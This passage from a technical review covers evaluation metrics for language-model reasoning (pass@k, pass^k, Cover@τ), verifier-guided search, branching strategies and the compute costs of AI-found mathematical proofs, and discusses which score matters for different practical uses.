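*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) found that the best strategy also depends on the model and the PRM. With a strategy chosen for each case, a 1-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Search can help small models a lot when the PRM suits them, so the result from Cinquin and colleagues does not apply to every pairing of model and PRM.

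### Guiding samples without narrowing them

Beam search tends to fill up with variations of one solution, because the highest-scoring partial solutions often share a parent. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on 100 MATH problems. They defined diversity as 1 minus the average overlap in wording between complete solutions to the same problem. Ordinary sampling had a diversity of 0.487, and beam search had 0.147 or 0.140, depending on the scorer.

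One scorer estimated whether each step was correct, and the other estimated the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. The choice of scorer had a large effect on accuracy. The average in the table covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6% | 56.0% | 47.9% | 587 |
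| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 63.4% | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Beam search, step correctness | 77.4% | 44.8% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search, future success | 80.1% | 64.8% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Verifier-guided self-consistency | 81.1% | 70.3% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

With the step scorer, beam search beat voting on MATH but scored below a single sample on average. The scorer was trained on data from MATH, so it was less reliable elsewhere. It also gave high scores to steps that were correct but useless. On one problem about a sequence of numbers, the search kept computing more terms, each with a nearly perfect score, and never began the proof.

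When Fadeeva and colleagues took a majority vote over the five completed solutions in the beam, instead of choosing the one with the highest score, the average rose from 46.0% to 57.0%. The beam often contained a correct answer that the step scorer did not score highest, so the narrow beam was not the main reason for the low average.

In the paper's own method, verifier-guided self-consistency, the model proposes a next step and the program accepts it with probability $(VQ)^\alpha$. The scores V and Q estimate the chance that the step is correct and the chance of future success, and α sets how strongly they count. If the program rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favouring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions independently this way and takes a majority vote.

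With perfect estimates, α = 1 and no limit on proposals, this procedure would sample the model's correct solutions in their original proportions, removing errors without favouring one correct method over another. In practice, it only approximates this. At α = 10, the best setting on average, it reached the limit of five proposals in 67% of steps.

The solutions were still more varied than those from beam search, with a diversity of about 0.28 on MATH. At α = 5, at least one of the five solutions was correct for 85 of the 100 MATH problems, compared with 80 for ordinary sampling and 78 and 82 for the two kinds of beam search. On 100 olympiad problems, the figures were 52, 46, 43 and 46, in the same order. The method was ahead on both tests, but only by a few problems.

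The token counts understate the method's computation because the verifier had about five times as many parameters as the generator. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that their method used 6.5 times as much computation as the plain vote of 25. More votes might have closed some of the gap, although going from 5 votes to 25 raised the average by only 3.2 points.

### Where to branch

A program can also branch from a finished solution by returning to some point in it and sampling new endings. This saves tokens because the branches share their beginning. If 16 new endings start halfway through on average, the resulting 17 solutions, including the original, take about as many tokens as 9 sampled separately. But every new ending keeps any mistake made before its branching point.

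Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, compared ways to choose the points where a solution branches. For each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote one solution and then four new endings from each of four points in it, giving 17 answers. The pass rate is the share of problems for which at least one of the 17 is correct. Sibling diversity measures how much the endings from the same point differ in meaning.

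| Branching points | Pass rate | Sibling diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 0.080 |
| Equally spaced | 13.3% | 0.085 |
| Steps that later text attends to most | 14.7% | 0.087 |
| Tokens with the highest entropy | 12.0% | 0.107 |
| Same, spaced at least 10% apart | 15.3% | 0.101 |
| Sentences with the highest average entropy | 17.3% | 0.105 |

Branching at the most uncertain tokens gave the most varied endings but one of the lowest pass rates. These tokens tend to cluster, so the search kept resampling the same short passage. Spacing out the branch points helped, and branching at whole sentences chosen by their average entropy helped more. Local diversity is therefore a poor guide to coverage if all the variety occurs in one part of the solution.

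The evidence is limited because the gap between 17.3% and 12.0%, averaged over five runs, is less than two problems. Training results point the same way but are also modest. Yu and colleagues used sentence-based branching in reinforcement learning, with more branches for problems the model usually failed and a bonus for varied correct endings. Averaged over five mathematics tests, their method gave Qwen3-4B-Base a pass@k of 60.4%, compared with 58.3% for GRPO, and a pass@1 of 31.3%, compared with 30.1%. For pass@k, k was 8 on one test and 64 on the others.

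Tree-based training also took more than twice as long as GRPO in these experiments (60 hours versus 26), although both generated a similar number of tokens. The program has to finish the first solutions before it can branch from them, so it cannot generate everything in parallel.

### Branching over ideas

Another way to diversify a search is to branch once, over the general approach, and leave the individual steps to ordinary sampling. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as a concept generator that lists up to ten ideas for solving a problem. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not trained, divides its attempts among these ideas. The concept generator's reward for a list is the larger model's success rate when using the best idea in it.

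An earlier version of the idea, without training, had reportedly beaten repeated sampling. Labiad and colleagues found that the comparison had used sampling settings that limited randomness. When they allowed more randomness in both methods, the advantage disappeared in 24 of 25 model pairings. They kept the more random settings for their own tests, which used 1,000 problems that the larger model had failed to solve in 128 earlier attempts.

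| Method | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 0.23% | 19.0% |
| Ten generic hints | 0.32% | 22.6% |
| Ideas from the untrained 7B model | 0.77% | 28.9% |
| Ideas from the untrained 32B model | 0.82% | 33.8% |
| Ideas from the trained 7B model | 2.18% | 39.2% |

Training raised both scores, so in this case coverage increased without reducing precision. Listing the ideas took less than 0.3% of the computation needed for the 128 answers. However, training took a lot of computation because scoring the small model's lists required 1,024 answers from the large model for every problem.

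Labiad and colleagues selected problems on which repeated sampling had failed, which somewhat favours the new method. Two controls suggest that this explains only a small part of the gain. Generic hints raised pass@128 by less than 4 points, and ideas written for a different problem raised it by about 5 points. The trained generator also raised the pass@128 of Llama-3.3-70B, a model it had not been paired with before, from 26.2% to 34.3% on the same problems. On a second set of hard problems, Llama gained only 1.5 points at k = 128, and its pass@1 fell slightly.

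Spreading 128 attempts over ten ideas instead of one raised pass@128 from 22.7% to 39.8% without affecting pass@1. Suppose one idea in ten gives a success probability of 0.05 and the other nine give none. The average attempt then succeeds with probability 0.005, whether the attempts all use one randomly chosen idea or are spread over all ten. But the chance of at least one success is 10% if all 128 attempts use one random idea, and 49% if each idea gets about 13 attempts.

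### When a sharper model searches better

A sharper model does better when it already ranks the right steps near the top, the solution is long, and nothing checks progress along the way. Raising the probability of each right step from 1/16 to 1/4 makes a four-step solution 256 times as likely. But if the model ranks one of those steps too low, sharpening makes the whole solution harder to find.

A reliable step checker removes most of this penalty for diversity. With b = 16 and four steps, 4,096 whole attempts find the proof only 6% of the time. If a checker could recognize the right step, the search could settle each step before sampling the next, and 64 samples per step, or 256 sampled steps in total, would find the proof 94% of the time. Lean alone cannot identify the right step, because it accepts every valid tactic, including those that lead nowhere. A prover also needs an estimate of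 which valid steps bring it closer to the goal.

A sharper model is safer when the step scorer is weak. Suppose 5% of wrong steps receive a misleadingly high score, and the beam search considers 24 candidates at each step. If 20% of a sharper model's candidates are wrong, the chance that at least one wrong candidate gets a misleadingly high score is 21%. If 60% of a more diverse model's candidates are wrong, the chance is 52%. This risk recurs at every step of the search.

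## Which score matters in practical use

In the search experiments, the better model depended on the length of the solution and the quality of the scorer. Practical uses differ in more ways, and four facts about a task largely determine which score its user should look at:

- **Checking.** Does a reliable checker exist that can test an attempt before anyone relies on it?
- **Cost.** How much money and time does an attempt take, including the time to check it?
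- **Reversibility.** Can the user discard or undo a wrong attempt?
- **Repetition.** Is one success enough, or does the system have to succeed every time?

The table applies these scores to four uses. Its last column follows from how the scores work, not from measurements of deployed systems. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k attempts succeed.

| Use | Reliable checker | Cost of an attempt | Wrong attempt | One success enough | Most relevant score |
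|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Low to very high | Easy to discard | Yes | Pass@k, at a k the user can afford |
| Bug fix with tests | Partial | Moderate | Easy to discard if noticed | Yes | Verified success |
| Answer to a question | Usually none | Low | The reader may act on it | Yes, if it is the answer shown | Greedy accuracy or pass@1 |
| Refunds and bookings | Rarely in time | Low | Hard to undo | No | Pass^k |

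### Computer-checked mathematics

Formal proof comes closest to meeting the conditions that make pass@k useful. A failed proof wastes only the computation spent on it, one correct proof is enough, and Lean can check proofs without a person reading them.

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified every step with several proof-checking programs. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science, adds that two tools compared the theorem with the statement of the hypothesis already in Lean's mathematics library. This comparison matters because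 a false positive is most likely to get past Lean as a valid proof of the wrong statement. With checks this strict, the highest achievable rate of verified success is close to 1 even when a single attempt almost never works.

Neither Alpöge nor Anthropic appears to have disclosed how many attempts the proof took. Quanta Magazine's weekly news column *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major role, but gives no count. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a timeline of advances from October 6 to November 16. The amount of computation is also unknown, as Grey Enlightenment's personal blog post *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) pointed out on the day of the release. The proof is a clear case of successful search with a reliable checker, but without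 these figures nobody outside the project can estimate pass@1 or pass@k from it.

The companies disclosed more about three other results. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, with speeds in a fluid that starts at rest growing without limit in a finite time. Along the way, they settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. In August, Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros of the zeta function lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised this to 67.2%.

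| Result | Agents | Time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion |
| Euler | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not given separately |
| Zeros of the zeta function | About 60 | A day and a half, after an earlier session | 31 million |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

The attempts were not independent, so none of these numbers is a k in the sense of pass@k. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI gave different groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, and later passed the most useful insights from each group to the others. When the Euler result came in, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. This resembles the earlier experiments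 that spread attempts over several ideas, except that these groups could learn from one another. OpenAI reports no comparison run without the varied instructions, so we can only infer how much the diversity contributed.

Another limit of pass@k is that it gives no credit for a useful result on a different problem, such as the zeta result. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. In a second session, it coordinated the 60 agents and found the better bound instead, but pass@k on the original problem counts the whole effort as a failure.

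### The missing denominator

Coverage is the fraction of attempted problems that a model solves, but announcements of solved problems usually give only the number solved. For example, OpenAI presented solutions to ten open problems from its then-unreleased model Astra. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not say how many problems Astra failed to solve or what those attempts cost.

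OpenAI's much larger release of October 6 has the same gap. Quanta Magazine counts 377 results and Williams counts 706. Quanta Magazine reports that almost all came from a simple prompt, which suggests that people did little to steer the model. This does not show how many times the model ran on each problem, or how many problems it failed to solve.

Benchmarks with a fixed list of problems avoid this difficulty. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published the referee reports along with the solutions. Ten problems are too few for a precise score, but the failures are still informative.

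### What another attempt is worth

With a reliable checker, the right number of attempts depends on their cost. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and succeeds with probability 0.1, and a solution is worth $50. If the user has to run all the attempts at once, the k-th one adds $50 × 0.1 × 0.9^{k-1}$ dollars of expected value. That stays above $1 up to the 16th attempt, where coverage is 81%. Running attempts in parallel mostly saves time. A user who can wait can run them one after another and stop at the first success, which always ends in a solution and costs less because it takes ten attempts on average.

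In practice the user does not know p, and every failure makes a low value more likely. If all values of p between 0 and 1 seem equally likely at first, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after m failures is 1/(m + 2). With the same costs, continuing stops being worthwhile after about 48 failures.

For a famous problem, the acceptable cost is far higher. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost of solving Navier–Stokes in the "millions of dollars". Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used across all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million, which roughly agrees with the executives' figure, though the internal model may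 have cost more or less to run.

Checking attempts also costs money, which can limit k more than the cost of sampling does. If an expert had to spend $4 worth of time on each attempt in the example, even the first attempt would only break even. A referee can take much longer to check a written proof of a research result than a model takes to write it. High coverage is of little use then, because nobody will read a hundred proofs to find the correct one.

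### Proofs and answers without a reliable checker

Experts can also be wrong about a written proof. In February 2026, OpenAI submitted attempts at all ten problems in the first round of First Proof. It later judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had also thought its attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis from others.

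Adding a Lean proof helps only if it matches the written one. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. Lean certifies the formal theorem, so the mismatch does not put the result in doubt. But a mathematician who wants to learn the argument from the written proof has to check it separately.

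*Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, by Naskręcki, gives a small example of coverage without a checker. A model made eleven independent attempts at one arithmetic geometry problem under identical conditions. The answer was a single large integer, and one attempt got it right. The standard estimator gives a pass@1 of 1/11, or 0.09, and a pass@5 of 5/11, or 0.45. With so few attempts, a 95% interval for p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, runs from 0.002 to 0.41. A user who didn't know the answer could not have found it by voting, since it occurred only once.

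The problem needed seven steps, each with its own insight, and most of those insights appeared somewhere in the eleven attempts. If the steps succeeded independently and equally often, a success rate of about 0.71 per step would produce one correct answer in eleven attempts. A reliable way to check individual steps would therefore have helped far more than additional complete attempts, though the experiment did not test this.

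When a user sees only one answer, the score that matters is greedy accuracy or pass@1 for the model alone, and verified success for a system that draws several answers and selects one. In earlier examples, a judge choosing among eight patches and a majority vote on the AIME each added about 9 points. Both methods could work without the reference answers.

A published score for parallel attempts is hard to interpret without the number of attempts and the selection method. If a developer selects answers with the benchmark's hidden tests, the score is pass@k, which users without such tests will not reach. The score is a better guide to what users will get if the developer selects answers with tests that come with the task or with a separate scoring model.

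### Actions that cannot be undone

Discarding failed attempts works for proofs and for patches that nobody has installed. Iyengar's software agent, for example, could make 22 attempts at a repair and submit the best-rated one. An agent that sends an email or issues a refund cannot do this, because its failed attempts also have effects.

Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of doing something harmful and irreversible. Over 16 attempts, the chance of at least one such action is $1-0.98^{16}$, or 28%. This risk grows with k by the same formula as coverage. Running the attempts in an isolated copy of the system removes the problem if the copy behaves like the original and something reliable decides which attempt to carry out. Otherwise, the user cannot work in the way pass@k assumes.

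### Pass^k: succeeding every time

Someone who hands a routine task to an agent needs it to succeed on every occasion. τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k for this purpose. If the attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass}^k=p^k,$$

averaged over tasks. With p = 0.9, all eight of eight attempts succeed with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. To bring this up to 90%, p has to rise to 0.987. Pass@8 for the same task is already above 0.9999999 at p = 0.9, so it would not register the improvement.

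At the same pass@1, uneven success rates across tasks also raise pass^k and lower pass@k. For example, two models could both have a pass@1 of 0.9, one by succeeding with probability 0.9 on every task and the other by always succeeding on 90% of tasks and always failing on the rest. The first has a pass@8 of almost 1 and a pass^8 of 0.43, while the second has 0.90 on both. The polarization that lowers pass@k during training can therefore raise pass^k, and a user who needs dependable results may prefer the polarized model. The user can also learn which tasks not to give it.

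Estimating pass^k takes the same care as estimating pass@k. If c of n attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the share of groups of k attempts that contain only successes. With 9 successes in 10 attempts and k = 8, this is 9/45, or 0.20. Substituting 9/10 for p gives 0.43 instead. That looks more natural, but it is too high on average, just as the corresponding shortcut for pass@k is too low.

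If greedy decoding always gives the same output for identical inputs, a task solved once is solved every time those inputs repeat, and pass^k over those repeats equals greedy accuracy for every k. In practice, inputs vary because customers phrase the same request differently and the records an agent reads change from day to day.

Evaluators can measure consistency by asking a model each question several times and adding close variants of it. Suppose a model answers 97% of questions correctly on a single try, and the test then requires five correct answers out of five. If the model fails on the same 3% of questions every time, its score stays at 97%. If it instead has a 97% chance of answering any given question correctly on each try, its score falls to 86%.

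A score that includes variants of a question differs from pure pass^k because a variant can be harder than the original. Short questions are also a poor test of how consistent agents are in practical use. Agents are probably less consistent over long tasks because they have more chances to make a mistake.

### Cover@τ and the ranking of training methods

Pass^k compresses reliability into one number for a chosen k. The curve G(τ) from Dragoi and colleagues, the share of problems solved with probability at least τ, keeps more detail. They call it Cover@τ. The earlier argument that pass@k is a weighted average of this curve works for pass^k too. Since $p^k$ is the integral of $k\tau^{k-1}$ from 0 to p,

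$$\text{pass}^k=\int_0^1 k\tau^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Pass@8 puts 83% of its weight on thresholds below 0.2, and pass^8 puts 83% on thresholds above 0.8. Pass@1 weights all thresholds equally.

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods and tested it on kinds of problems it had not seen in training. In Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated problems, they trained on two algebra tasks and tested on integration. For OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems, they averaged results over five tasks. The table gives percentages.

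| Method | Reasoning Gym: pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 | OMEGA: pass@1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

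GSPO is a variant of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. KL-Cov limits the updates that reduce randomness the most, and the unlikeliness reward favours correct answers to which the model assigned a low probability.

On Reasoning Gym, GRPO leads at pass@1 and at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.8 it is at least 7 points behind KL-Cov and PPO. On OMEGA, GSPO has the lowest score of the trained models at τ = 0.2 and the second highest at τ = 0.8. GRPO and GSPO are almost equal at pass@1 on OMEGA, but they suit different users. With a checker and 16 attempts, a problem at τ = 0.2 is solved at least 97% of the time, so GRPO's wider coverage is useful. Without a checker, a user can safely rely on the model only for problems at high τ.

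Large-k coverage can mislead such a user, as the untrained model's results show. The model solves 15% of the OMEGA problems in at least 20% of attempts, but only 1% of them in at least 80% of attempts. On one OMEGA task, its coverage was strong when the required success rate was below 1%, but had dropped sharply at 2.5%, or one success per 40 attempts on average. Its lead in pass@k at large k came from these very rare successes.

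The table has no error margins, so small gaps, such as the one between GRPO and the unlikeliness reward on OMEGA at τ = 0.8 (0.04 points before rounding), are not evidence of a real difference. KL-Cov's lead on OMEGA is large at every threshold. Cover@τ, as measured here, is based only on the final answer, like pass@k, but lucky guesses affect it much less when τ is high.

### Real differences and sampling noise

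Models with similar averages may still be reliable on different problems. A company could then keep several models and send each problem to the one most likely to solve it. But sampling noise can easily make models look specialized when they aren't, as Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) show in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*.

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, five times with GRPO on the same 400 geometry problems, changing only the random seed. They sampled 16 answers from each model for each of 240 test problems. A hypothetical selector that chose the model that appeared best on each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more problems at τ = 0.10 than the best single model.

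Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are high by chance. Suppose all five models solve a problem with probability 0.05, below the threshold. A model appears to reach the threshold if at least 2 of its 16 answers are correct, which happens 19% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five appears to reach it is 65%, so the selector seems to do better than a single model even though all five are equally likely to solve the problem.

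To measure this effect, Cakiroglu and colleagues took the 80 right-or-wrong results for each problem and randomly divided them among five imaginary models, which removed any real difference between models on that problem. The selector still appeared to gain 9.6 points on average, compared with the original 11.3. In a separate check, they used half of the answers to each problem to choose a model and the other half to score it, and the advantage shrank to 2.0 points.

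The remaining difference was not statistically significant at τ = 0.10 (p = 0.074, or 0.063 in a version of the test that allows some models to be better overall). The models may still differ, because in simulations with a true advantage of about 5 points, the tests detected it only half the time. With 64 answers per model instead of 16, they would have detected it 90% of the time.

Cakiroglu and colleagues also tried to use the apparent advantage. They tested routers, programs that assign each problem to a model before seeing any answers. On 23.3% of the problems, some models reached the threshold and others did not. A router had to choose correctly on more than 51.8% of these to beat the best single model, and none of those tested showed a detectable gain. Neither did mixing the models at random, voting, or averaging their weights.

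Real specialization does occur. When the researchers trained models on different datasets with a stronger recipe, both tests detected it, and a router gained at high reliability thresholds. The study covers small models and mostly geometry, so it doesn't show how often commercial models specialize. Its advice to shuffle the stored results before building a router, and check how much of the gap remains, carries over more easily.

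### Models meant for further training

Further reinforcement learning is the strongest reason to preserve coverage in a model whose final users will see only one answer. The training program has a checker, discards wrong attempts, and can improve the model from a single success.

Pass@k and pass^k together show how much such a program can learn from. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO learns from a group of G attempts only if some succeed and some fail. The chance that they all fail is $(1-p)^G$, and the chance that they all succeed is $p^G$. Averaged over problems, the share of groups that produce a learning signal is therefore

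$$1-\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^G]-\mathbb{E}[p^G]=\text{pass@}G-\text{pass}^G.$$

Model A solves half its problems with p = 0.9 and the rest with p = 0.01, while model B solves every problem with p = 0.3. For groups of 16, A has a pass@16 of 0.574 and a pass^16 of 0.093, so 48% of its groups produce a training signal, compared with 99.7% of B's. A is the better model to give to users today because it has the higher pass@1, but B produces about twice as many useful groups for training.

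A reward signal does not guarantee improvement, because lucky guesses also earn rewards, and the earlier experiments showed that practice on problems the model already solves can reduce coverage on others. Still, several measurements suggest that keeping coverage during training can lead to better reliability by the end of it. Dang and colleagues averaged early and late weights to get starting points that reached a higher pass@1 with less data. KL-Cov, which limits the loss of randomness during training, had the highest score at τ = 0.8 on both of Dragoi and colleagues' test sets.

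Training for pass@k can lower an intermediate model's pass@1, so a developer who judges every checkpoint by its single-answer score might discard the one that further training would improve most. But if that checkpoint is released without further training to users who see only one answer, they get less accurate answers and no benefit from the extra coverage.
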